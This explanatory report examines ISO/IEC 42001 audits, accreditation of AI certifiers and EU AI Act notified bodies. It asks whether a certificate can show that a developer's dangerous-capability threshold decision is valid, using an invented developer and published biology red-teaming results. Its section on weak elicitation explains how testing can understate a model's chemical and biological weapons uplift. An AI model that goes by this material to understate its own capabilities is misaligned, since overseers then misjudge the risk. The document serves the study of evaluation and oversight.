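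In stage 2 the auditors examine how the system works in practice. They compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 and, as the general standard requires (9.2.1.4), with the processes and documents the client has developed for its management system. Under ISO/IEC 42006 they must also confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures" (9.3.2.2).

This means the auditors should check whether a client follows its safety framework, if the client has made the framework part of its management system. If Tarn committed in its framework to four weeks of elicitation before each release and the records showed one, Hollis should raise a nonconformity. One week would satisfy the clause if Tarn had committed to only that much.

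ISO/IEC 42006 does allow auditors to question, to some extent, whether the client's choices are good enough. The auditors must ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls on the basis of its risk assessment (9.2.1.2), and the certifier must ensure that the assessment adequately reflects the client's activities (9.2.1.3). If Tarn trained a model with strong biology skills and its risk assessment left out weapons, Hollis would have good grounds to object. The standard is also slightly stricter about results. It has auditors check whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system, while the general standard has them check whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its objectives.

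### Evidence and findings

The methods for gathering evidence come entirely from the general standard. Auditors interview people, observe activities and review documents and records (9.4.4.2). The list is open-ended, so a certifier could test an AI model, but neither standard requires it. LRQA includes "functional testing" in its audits, but the items it lists for testing are mostly controls, committees and procedures. It also refers to representative sampling of controls that affect the quality of a product or service.

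Auditors check only a sample of the available information (9.4.4.1), and neither standard sets the sample size. If Tarn has records of 40 test runs, the team might read eight and miss a serious mistake in the ninth. The audit leader must explain at the closing meeting that sampling creates some uncertainty (9.4.7.2), and the audit report, which goes to the client, must carry a disclaimer about sampling (9.4.8.2). EY CertifyPoint put a similar warning on the certificate it issued to Google Cloud, which the standards do not require.

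When auditors find a nonconformity, they must record it against a specific requirement, with the evidence, and must not suggest its cause or a solution (9.4.5.3). An auditor who thinks Tarn's testing is poor science needs to find a clause or a Tarn procedure that the testing violates in order to record a nonconformity. LRQA grades nonconformities as major or minor. A major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the system, or a situation that raises significant doubt about whether the system can do what it should. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet significantly affected the system.

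If the audit evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, such as a safety risk, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier (9.4.3.2). They may then change the audit plan or end the audit. But the certifier generally may not tell anyone else about a particular client without that client's written consent, unless the law or the certification rules require it (8.4.3). If Hollis discovered that Tarn was about to release a dangerous model, it could refuse to certify Tarn, but these standards alone would not let it warn the public or the government.

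### The decision and the certificate

The auditors recommend whether to certify the client, but under the general standard, different people must make the decision (9.5.1.1). Before certifying Tarn, Hollis must verify that Tarn has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, Hollis only needs to accept Tarn's plan for correcting it (9.5.2). If Hollis cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 (9.5.3.2).

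This separation guards against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, but both the auditors and the decision-maker work for Hollis, which Tarn pays. Under a note to clause 7.2.2.2, the decision-maker can also have less technical competence in AI than the auditors, as long as a suitably qualified colleague reviews the audit report.

The general standard (8.2.2) requires the certificate to identify the client, the standard it was audited against, the relevant dates and the scope. The scope must describe the activities, products and services covered without being misleading or ambiguous. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability and state that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Tarn therefore cannot use it to put a mark of conformity on a model. ISO explains in the introduction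 to the standard that a product certification scheme can take the certificate into account to avoid repeating work. A product certifier would have to run that scheme under ISO/IEC 17065.

The general standard also restricts what clients say about their certificates. Hollis's contract with Tarn must forbid misleading statements, including any suggestion that Hollis has certified a product or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope (8.3.4). If Tarn breaks these terms, Hollis must act, and its options range from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action (8.3.5). In practice, enforcement depends on Hollis reading Tarn's marketing and being willing to object to it.

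On request, a certifier must disclose whether a certificate is current and what its scope is, although in exceptional cases a client can have access limited, for example for security reasons (8.1.2). A customer who cannot find the scope on a developer's website can ask the certifier. The certifier's duty does not cover the statement of applicability or the audit report.

### Surveillance and renewal

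A certificate lasts up to three years. The general standard requires surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires (9.1.3.2). The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision (9.1.3.3). Some certifiers visit more often. LRQA, for example, normally visits every six months.

Surveillance audits are shorter and need not cover the whole system. JSA's version sets the yearly time at about a third of the initial audit, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives the same fraction. Recertification should take at least two thirds of the time that a new initial audit would need. For Tarn, before any adjustments, the full cycle looks like this:

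| Audit | Calculation | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial certification | From the table | 17.5 |
| First surveillance | 17.5 × 1/3 | 5.8 |
| Second surveillance | 17.5 × 1/3 | 5.8 |
| Recertification | 17.5 × 2/3 | 11.7 |
| Total | | 40.8 |

Each surveillance audit covers internal audits, management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes to the system (9.6.2.2). Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the result. Its report must identify the current version of the statement of applicability and any significant changes since the last audit. The general standard lets the certifier maintain the certificate on the team leader's positive conclusion, without a new decision by someone outside the audit team, provided it has a system for referring serious problems to other qualified staff (9.6.1).

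A yearly visit is a slow check on a company that releases several models a year. If Hollis visits every November and Tarn releases a model in January, ten months may pass before an auditor looks at how Tarn approved it, and even then the release may not be in the auditor's sample. Tarn must tell Hollis without delay about matters that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard, such as major changes to its processes (8.5.3), but a new model developed under the same procedures might not require notice.

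Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 offers a partial remedy for high-risk or sensitive AI systems. The certifier must agree with the client on additional surveillance of the client's own monitoring. They can arrange extra audits or choose parameters that would reveal relevant changes in the AI systems. If the parameters show a change that leads the client to act, the certifier must consider whether further surveillance is necessary. Hollis and Tarn could make a sharp rise in a model's biology score one of the parameters, but the annex leaves that choice to them, and Hollis would first have to classify the model as high-risk or its purpose as sensitive.

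Certifiers can also audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or respond to a change (9.6.4.2). A Tarn employee who believed the company had skipped its promised tests could complain to Hollis, which would have to consider whether the management system was still effective (9.8.3). Hollis, Tarn and the employee would then decide together whether to make the complaint and its outcome public (9.8.11). If Hollis found a serious or persistent failure, it would have to suspend the certificate (9.6.5.2). If Tarn then did not resolve the problem in time, Hollis would have to withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope (9.6.5.4).

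## How do national accreditation bodies approve AI certifiers and assessors?

An accreditation body must check whether a certifier such as Hollis follows ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Accreditation Procedure for Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2026) explains how India's accreditation board does this. UKAS and NABCB's other counterparts work under the same international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, but the deadlines and assessment times given here are NABCB's.

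### Application, documents and office

If Hollis applied to NABCB, it would need to be working as a certifier already, normally for at least six months, and to have issued at least two certificates for the management system it wanted accreditation for. If it applied for several systems at once, one certificate for each would be enough. It would also need to have completed an internal audit and a management review. A new certifier's first clients therefore receive unaccredited certificates. NABCB may later let the certifier reissue them as accredited ones if the certifier can show that its earlier work met the criteria.

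NABCB checks that it has assessors qualified for the job and may look into the backgrounds of Hollis's owners. Hollis can object in writing to a particular assessor, for example because of a conflict of interest.

Assessors first spend about three days reviewing Hollis's manuals and procedures, using a clause-by-clause checklist that Hollis has partly filled in. If the documents still fall short after a third review, NABCB may reject the application.

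The office assessment normally takes four assessor days for one management system. The assessors have unrestricted access to certification records, including client files, complaints and auditors' qualifications. They can also demand financial records if they suspect fraud. At this stage someone from outside Hollis could read its report on Tarn, ask how it calculated 17.5 auditor days, and check whether the auditors had the AI experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires.

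### Watching a real audit

NABCB's assessors also watch the certifier conduct audits, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. For a first accreditation, they normally attend both stages of one client's initial audit. If the certifier has no new client, they can watch one recertification audit or two surveillance audits instead.

At least a week beforehand, Hollis would have to send NABCB the client's application, its own estimate of audit time, the audit plan and proof of the auditors' qualifications. NABCB normally sends one assessor for each auditor, and at least half as many assessors as auditors. The assessors may ask for the client's documents and the evidence that the auditors saw, but they are assessing the auditors' work. They could fault Hollis's team for accepting a summary of Tarn's biology tests without asking for the records, but it isn't their job to decide whether the tests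 were good science.

For quality management, NABCB groups 39 economic sectors into clusters. It watches at least one audit in each cluster over a certifier's first two accreditation cycles. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) specifies no sectors for AI. Each certifier defines its own sectors and technical areas, based on AI risk, the complexity of the processing and the client's business. The certifier uses them to decide what its auditors need to know and when to bring in experts.

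This leaves a gap for frontier developers, because the AI criteria don't require NABCB to watch a certifier audit a company that trains large models before the certifier takes one on. Hollis could show its competence at a bank with one chatbot and then certify Tarn under the same accreditation. NABCB's assessors could object if Hollis had set no competence criteria for that kind of work, but they would be judging Hollis's paperwork rather than how well it carries out such an audit.

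### The decision, and what happens afterwards

NABCB grades the nonconformities that its assessors find as critical, major or minor. Any evidence that certificates may not rest on sound judgement is critical, and the certifier has 30 days to deal with it. The certifier has 60 days to deal with a major nonconformity, such as missing liability insurance, and 90 days for a minor one.

An accreditation committee then decides, generally by unanimous agreement without a vote. Its members must not have taken part in the assessment or, in the previous two years, had a relationship with the applicant that could influence them. They can consider complaints and the applicant's market reputation as well as the assessors' reports. The process should take no more than a year, though NABCB can allow a second year.

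Excluding witnessing and the review of corrections, the normal allowance is 8.5 assessor days: three for documents, four for the office and one and a half for the final report. Hollis would spend about twice that on Tarn alone.

A first accreditation lasts three years and each renewal four. NABCB visits the certifier's office every year, normally for two assessor days, and observes further audits. Every quarter it collects information on new certificates, and it may request audit reports at random or speak to certified clients directly. A complaint or a sign of fraud can lead to an unannounced assessment.

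NABCB pays for those surprise visits itself, but certifiers pay fees for most of its other work. NABCB therefore has a financial relationship with the companies it judges, much as Hollis has with Tarn. A certifier that finds one accreditation body too strict may also be able to go to another. In the United States, for instance, both ANAB and IAS accredit certifiers of AI management systems.

NABCB can suspend a certifier for many reasons, including giving false information, faking records and failing to correct nonconformities. It gives notice and normally allows 15 days to respond. A suspension lasts up to six months, during which the certifier may not issue accredited certificates in the suspended area. The certifier needs permission from NABCB's chief executive even to carry out surveillance of existing clients.

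If the certifier does not fix the problems, NABCB can withdraw its accreditation. All the certifier's accredited certificates then count as unaccredited. The certifier must tell its clients and, within three months, replace their certificates or help them move to another certifier. It must wait at least a year before applying again. Tarn's certificate could therefore lose its accredited status because of what Hollis did elsewhere.

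### How accreditation bodies added AI

UKAS began with a pilot, which six certifiers applied to join in 2024, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation*, a notice from a British association for measurement and testing. UKAS was then still working out what its assessors needed to know and how they should assess applicants. It hoped to begin assessments that autumn, and granted its first accreditation, to the British certifier BSI, in November 2025. It has since ended the pilot and handles applications through its ordinary operations team, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

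The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme on 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). India's accreditation board still listed the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 in its general procedure in February 2026, and aligned its AI criteria with the published version in April.

Accreditation bodies approved several certifiers before the AI-specific standard was final. The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), had accredited BSI by 9 December 2024 (BSI, 2024), seven months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006. RvA could apply the general standard, and perhaps a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, but not the final minimum qualifications for AI auditors. AWS, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also received their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

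European accreditation bodies agreed to close this gap in November 2025. Their regional group, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for accrediting certifiers of AI management systems, according to its *Highlights of the 59th General Assembly*.

### Which certifier was first?

Several certifiers advertise being first, but often by different measures. BSI (2025) called itself the first certification body in the world accredited by UKAS for this work. UKAS confirms this claim, which covers only UKAS accreditations. When ANAB accredited it too, BSI (2026) claimed to be the first to hold accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and RvA together. The table gives the order of accreditation as far as public announcements establish it.

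| Accreditation body | Certifier | Date | Was it first there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | Schellman | Probably by November 2024 | Yes |
| RvA (Netherlands) | BSI | Announced December 2024 | Earliest dated announcement |
| JAS-ANZ (Australia and New Zealand) | Intertek | Announced July 2025 | Not established |
| Standards Council of Canada | MHM Advisory | Reported September 2025 | Yes |
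| UKAS (Britain) | BSI | Announced November 2025 | Yes |

Schellman's accreditation date is inferred from the certificate it issued to AWS, which AWS announced in November 2024. If that date is right, ANAB granted its first accreditation slightly before the Dutch body, RvA, accredited BSI. The order of RvA's own accreditations is less certain because DNV, a Norwegian certifier it also accredited, describes itself as one of the first worldwide.

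ANAB later accredited others in the United States. Coalfire (2025) announced its accreditation in June 2025, DEKRA (2025) in November and DQS (2026) the following February. UKAS also accredited ISOQAR, according to EW News, and TÜV NORD. Both say they were among the first it accredited. Intertek (2025) obtained its accreditation from the joint body for Australia and New Zealand.

Six accreditation bodies have accredited at least eleven certifiers, counting those in these announcements and Mastermind, which IAS accredited. The true total for late 2026 is probably higher, because a certifier can appear on a register without issuing a press release.

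### Recognition abroad

A customer outside Britain can rely on UKAS's accreditation only if they trust UKAS. Two associations used to run the arrangements that support this trust. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) dealt mainly with certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) with laboratories and inspection bodies. They agreed in 2019 to create a single organisation, and Global ACI replaced them on 1 January 2026.

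Existing recognition continued without interruption, according to the letter to regulators that NATA published. Accreditation bodies can keep using the old IAF and ILAC marks until an expected end date of 1 January 2029. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) reported in August that Global ACI had paused introducing its new mark while it registered the trademark in member economies.

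Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, had not joined Global ACI by spring 2026 and attended its April meetings only as an observer (DAkkS, 2026). DAkkS had sent a letter of intent in December 2025, but European accreditation bodies wanted changes to Global ACI's statutes first, and the German economics ministry would make the final decision.

The merger did not bring AI into the worldwide arrangement. IAF (2025) recommended that Global ACI recognise the schemes on IAF's final list, which omits AI. deGRANDSON's *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, a page from a training company, listed nine endorsed management-system standards in April 2026, not including ISO/IEC 42001. Europe's decision on ISO/IEC 42006 should make its members' work more consistent, but a region cannot add a scope to the worldwide arrangement.

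Asia-Pacific remains the exception. The regional list from APAC (2026) includes AI, but this does not show that every member has passed an evaluation in that field. ANAB, for example, belongs to the Asia-Pacific arrangement but lists no regional recognition for AI.

Earlier standards took years to gain worldwide recognition. The anti-bribery standard was published in 2016 and the compliance management standard in 2021, and deGRANDSON dates the recognition of both to August 2025, nine and four years later. At the same pace, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, would gain recognition between 2027 and 2032. This estimate is based on only two cases, and strong demand for AI certificates could shorten the wait.

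Recognition among accreditation bodies also does not oblige governments or customers to accept a certificate. According to DAkkS, they are obliged to only where a country's law or, in a voluntary scheme, a contract refers to the arrangement. Global ACI offers a model clause for this purpose, which requires accreditation by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". For AI certificates this wording is ambiguous, because the relevant standard could be ISO/IEC 17021-1, for which many accreditation bodies qualify, or ISO/IEC 42001, for which a buyer outside Asia-Pacific may find none. A contract that uses the clause for an AI certificate should therefore name the standard.

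### Unaccredited certificates

Unless a law or contract requires accreditation, very little stops a company from selling unaccredited certificates to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies have power mainly over the certifiers they have accredited. NABCB, for example, can suspend a certifier that wilfully misuses the NABCB symbol or issues an accredited certificate for work outside its accredited scope. It can also suspend a certifier for issuing certificates against the standards that accreditation bodies themselves apply, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, because those certificates could be mistaken for accreditation. A company that never sought accreditation has none to lose, so these sanctions do not affect it as long as it does not use an accreditation body's symbol.

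Lack of accreditation can also be temporary. BSI certified KPMG Australia in November 2024, the month before BSI announced its Dutch accreditation. DQS (2025) was offering certification worldwide by April 2025, ten months before it announced accreditation from ANAB. NABCB's entry conditions require a period of certifying without accreditation. Unaccredited certifiers therefore include experienced ones waiting for approval as well as companies that would fail an assessment.

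Accredited certifiers may issue both accredited and non-accredited certificates, and UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation* lists a separate policy on those that do. A certifier may also hold accreditation for quality management but not for AI, so its name alone does not show whether an AI certificate is accredited.

IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body. A buyer who receives a certificate can make a similar check:

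- find the accreditation body's symbol and the certifier's accreditation number on the certificate
- look up the certifier on that accreditation body's own register, and confirm that its scope includes ISO/IEC 42001 and that its accreditation is not suspended
- search for the certificate itself in the IAF CertSearch database.

The database check should become more useful as more certifiers upload their records. NABCB, for example, requires its AI certifiers to follow IAF's mandatory document on uploading data. A missing entry is a reason to ask the certifier for an explanation, though it does not prove that the certificate is unaccredited.

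A genuine accredited AI certificate may lack the IAF or Global ACI logo, so the common test of checking for the logo works badly for AI. deGRANDSON suggests questioning any supplier whose certificate lacks it, but also says that only endorsed standards qualify for the logo and that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

Evidence on the number of unaccredited certificates is poor. Accreditation bodies list the certifiers they have approved, and nobody has to report certificates issued outside the system. BSI, which competes with unaccredited audit providers for clients, warned in 2025 of a possible "wild west" of such providers but gave no figure for them.

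### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separately requires a notified body to check some high-risk AI systems. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to check products under EU law. A certificate from Hollis cannot legally replace this check.

Most providers of high-risk systems do not need a notified body, because the Act lets them check their own compliance for uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Biometric systems need a notified body if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own legislation requires, which often involves a notified body. The Act covers general-purpose models like Tarn's in a different chapter, under the supervision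 of the Commission's AI Office, so Tarn's capability threshold decision would not go to a notified body.

To become a notified body under the EU AI Act, an assessor applies to the notifying authority in the member state where it is established. The application describes the types of AI system and the assessment procedures it wants to cover. Accreditation helps but is not compulsory. An applicant may submit a certificate from its national accreditation body showing that it meets the Act's requirements, or other documentary evidence. A member state may also ask its accreditation body to assess and monitor applicants on the authority's behalf.

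If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate and two months if it did not. The assessor can start work if nobody objects.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. It must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. It must also have enough permanently available technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant AI systems, data and legal requirements. If it uses outside experts, it must know enough to evaluate their work.

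A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the Act examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can require more tests, and if it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. If other reasonable methods have failed, it can obtain access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. ISO/IEC 42006 gives Hollis no comparable powers. The notified body can judge for itself whether a test result supports a provider's claim, but only for systems and requirements that the Act covers.

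The rules on notified bodies began to apply on 2 August 2025. BSI was still being evaluated for designation that November. The Commission lists the bodies that member states have designated, and the scope of each designation, in its public NANDO database.

Under the original Act, the main duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Harmonised standards were running late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until the standards and other support were ready. Under the proposal, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement would also give member states more time to designate assessors.

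Providers of high-risk systems must have a quality-management system, whether or not they need a notified body. It must include a strategy for complying with the Act, and procedures for testing and validation, data management, monitoring after the AI system goes on sale, and reporting serious incidents to authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with parts of this list, but an organisation certified to it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses which parts of its business to include. The Act, by contrast, imposes its duty on the provider of each high-risk system and names health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests to protect.

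A separate European standard, EN 18286, addresses the Act's quality-management duty. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the standard, says organisations can integrate it with ISO/IEC 42001 to avoid duplicating work. The draft has an annex on how the two correspond, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore reuse many of its policies and records, but it must still find and fill the gaps. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, or common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can adopt where suitable harmonised standards are missing. This presumption applies only to the requirements that those standards or specifications cover. National or European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself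 create the presumption.

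## Can a management-system certificate show that a capability threshold decision is valid?

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 cannot show this by itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A finding that a model is below a threshold is valid only if the test tasks represent the dangerous capability, the testers elicited the model's abilities well enough, they know roughly how far off the result could be, and the cut-off matches the risk.
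2. A certification audit checks whether a developer conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 and follows its own procedures.
3. A developer can do both while any of the four conditions fails.

If these premises are true, a developer whose decision is invalid can hold the same certificate as a developer whose decision is valid.

### An invented case with 200 tasks

Suppose Tarn has made its safety framework part of its certified management system. Under the framework, testers give each new model 200 laboratory-planning tasks, with a standard prompt and no search tool. A model that completes at least 50 per cent of them counts as above the threshold. Tarn and the numbers in this case are invented.

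Tarn's new model completes 76 tasks, or 38 per cent. The testers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval:

0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) = 0.38 ± 0.067

The interval runs from about 31 to 45 per cent, entirely below the cut-off. The head of safety signs the decision, and Tarn releases the model without extra safeguards.

Hollis's auditors find an approved test plan, logs of all 200 runs, a correct calculation and a signature from the right person. Tarn has followed every procedure, so the auditors record no nonconformity.

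Three months later another team gives the same model a search tool, better instructions and more time for each task. It now completes 122 tasks, or 61 per cent. The model has not changed, so it could have done this on the day Tarn released it.

Tarn could not have detected the weak elicitation from the interval, which covers only sampling error, meaning how much the score might have differed with another 200 tasks of the same kind, run in the same way. The interval is calculated from the score and the number of tasks, and doesn't account for how hard the testers tried. With 2,000 tasks and the same weak elicitation, a score of 38 per cent would have an interval of about 36 to 40 per cent, and Tarn would have been more confident in the wrong conclusion.

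The other conditions can fail while the records look just as tidy.

| Condition | How it could fail at Tarn | What the auditors would find |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks represent the capability | The tasks test planning on paper, but novices get stuck on practical steps | An approved task list, used in full |
| Elicitation is sufficient | The testers use one standard prompt and no search tool | Logs that match the test plan |
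| Error is known | The interval leaves out grading mistakes and weak prompting | A correct calculation |
| Cut-off matches the risk | Tarn chose 50 per cent because it is a round number, but a model that scores 30 per cent could already help a novice | A documented cut-off with a manager's approval |

### A real decision: Claude Mythos 5.1

Real threshold decisions can be much messier than Tarn's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, records the company's decision that the model does not cross its "CB-2" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic already treats the model as having reached the lower CB-1 level, which concerns help for people with basic technical training.

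Anthropic drew on several kinds of evidence rather than relying on a single score. The evidence included red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Red teaming by outside and internal experts | Biologists gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. No expert placed it at the level of a world-leading expert |
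| A 16-hour exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease | Graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists from those of specialists, though the specialists scored slightly higher |
| An attempt by Anthropic's science fellows to design a dangerous agent | Reviewers rated the plans marginally feasible |
| Analysing and designing RNA sequences, compared with 57 skilled people | The model matched top performers in the US labour market |
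| Predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble | The model beat a simple use of an existing protein model |

Some of these results suggest that the model is at or near the threshold. In the crop exercise, the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. On both automated tests, the model exceeded a benchmark that Anthropic had set for notable capability, but Anthropic treats those tests as early indicators that cannot establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

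The decision therefore rested on a judgement about the model's weaknesses. Anthropic found that the model rarely produced new ideas, did not challenge users' poor strategies, sometimes misreported the scientific literature, and gave confident estimates and unworkable plans. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that these weaknesses stop the model from replacing a scarce specialist. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5, and called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

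Elicitation was a problem here too. The human testers generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safety training removed. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, which matters because the decision depends on those weaknesses. Anthropic also calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experts. In the RNA test, the model improved on every measure when it could study eight earlier attempts and had 24 hours instead of two. Tarn's jump from 38 to 61 per cent was the same kind of effect, but Anthropic looked for it and published it.

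Outsiders produced much of the evidence. For example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA results. But the system card does not report that any outside body judged whether the evidence supports the CB-2 conclusion.

Anthropic has had that kind of review for a different risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and did not change this finding when it updated the review.

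Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about a year when it published a safety conclusion that informed reviewers found poorly supported. The conclusion may still have been true. Nor does this show that the certifier did bad work, because its auditors may never have seen the argument for the conclusion.

A compliance audit of the Mythos 5.1 decision could check the records and approvals, but it would not settle whether a median score of 2 out of 4 is low enough.

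### Do the premises hold?

The condition about cut-offs has to cover any standard that separates "below" from "above", because Mythos 5.1 had no single cut-off score. Elicitation has to match what people who misuse the model could realistically achieve, which gets harder to estimate as tools improve, but it does not have to be perfect. Testers need only a rough idea of the error for a decision to be valid.

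Even in this looser form, each condition is necessary, and developers struggle to meet them. For example, Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening. It doubts that the scores are a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work biologically. Epoch AI, a research group, found from developers' model cards that automatically graded question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Such sets are easy to score and compare, but answering a question is quite different from making a weapon. It is also hard to say whether a cut-off matches the risk without an explicit numerical limit on risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frontier safety frameworks typically lack such limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

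A developer can also avoid relying on a finding that a model is below the threshold. In 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. Anthropic treats its models as CB-1 because it cannot say with full confidence whether they qualify. It also gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than some weaker models, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. An invalid finding does less harm when the developer adds a margin like this, so the argument about certificates matters most when a developer relies on the finding to leave safeguards out.

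*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats certification as evidence of how an organisation governs its systems, and assurance about how a particular system behaves as a separate task. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar distinction.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) address the question most directly in *CEDAR-42001*, writing that a conformity assessment "does not validate the technical security or safety properties" of the system an organisation governs. To show the gap, they divided the standard into 159 questions and applied them to a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles. The operator conformed on 89.9 per cent of the audit's rows, but only 34.3 per cent of the conforming rows reached their baseline for high assurance when they also scored the maturity of each practice. Other scoring methods gave between 22.4 and 46.2 per cent.

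Surve and colleagues made up the operator and its records to illustrate a method, so these percentages don't measure how often real certified companies fall short. Their real example is the Cruise accident of October 2023, in which a robotaxi stopped after a collision and then pulled over with a pedestrian still underneath it. The vehicle had lost track of the pedestrian's position and selected an unsafe manoeuvre, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Surve and colleagues argue that an operator could not tell from a list of nonconformities sorted by clause which of those layers to fix.

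The remaining premise is that a developer can conform while its decision is invalid. This is possible even with demanding procedures, though they make an invalid decision less likely to pass an audit. Suppose Tarn's framework told testers to keep improving the elicitation until three improvements in a row each added less than two percentage points. Stopping after one standard prompt would then be a nonconformity, and Hollis could find it. But testers in a hurry could satisfy the rule with three weak improvements, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a rule like this.

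### Objections to the argument

ISO/IEC 42001 calls for methods that "ensure valid results" but doesn't define what makes a result valid. Hollis could cite this clause to record a nonconformity if Tarn could give no reason for trusting its standard prompt. But Tarn could probably produce a reasonable-sounding memo, saying for instance that it had used the same prompt on earlier models and that the scores were repeatable. Some auditors would accept this and others would not, and a customer cannot tell from the certificate how strict Tarn's auditor was.

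Auditors must also determine whether the management system is effective. The general standard, as reproduced in NABCB's checklist, requires the audit report to cover the system's capability to meet "expected outcomes". How much this helps show that the threshold decision is valid depends on the objectives Tarn has set. If the objective is to complete every planned test before release, the auditors can confirm that Tarn met it. If the objective is to release no dangerous model without safeguards, they can confirm it only if they already know whether the model is dangerous, which is the question Tarn's threshold decision was meant to answer.

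Technical experts are more likely to find the error. A biosecurity specialist on Hollis's team might quickly notice that Tarn's testers had made very little effort. Neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor the general standard stops the specialist from rerunning some of the tasks with a better set-up, and a score of 61 per cent would expose the error. But neither standard requires this work, Tarn has to agree to the specialist's role in advance, and an audit with about 12 days of examination leaves little time for it. If the specialist did repeat the test, the evidence about the model would come from that test rather than from the certificate, and a customer could not learn from the certificate that the test had been repeated.

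Hollis may also expand the audit criteria to cover controls beyond Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Tarn could adopt a control requiring an outside laboratory to repeat every threshold test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends something similar. It argues that red teaming can become "certification-grade evidence of Responsible AI" if it is built into the management system, and that it would then survive changes of staff and suppliers.

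This is the best case for certification, because Hollis would check that the laboratory did the work and that Tarn acted on the results. But the evidence about the model would still come from the laboratory, and Tarn would write its own control and could write a weak one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of frontier developers should be able to set their own metrics and criteria, so that they do more than confirm the approach a company has already chosen. It also makes auditors responsible for protecting the validity of evaluations, a duty that ISO/IEC 42006 does not give Hollis.

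Audits catch real failures. Suppose one of Tarn's testers had scored 57 per cent using the search tool, and a manager had left that run out of the decision record. An auditor could find the omission by comparing the logs with the record, and could also notice missing logs or tests that Tarn ran only after the release. Such audits would be useful, since the *International AI Safety Report* describes outside checks of whether developers follow their frameworks as limited, and says that no standardised external audits exist.

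Such findings are strong evidence against a decision, but an audit that finds no problems is only weak evidence for it. The auditors may have sampled the wrong records, or the tester may never have tried the search tool, which would leave no log to find.

### Is a certificate indirect evidence?

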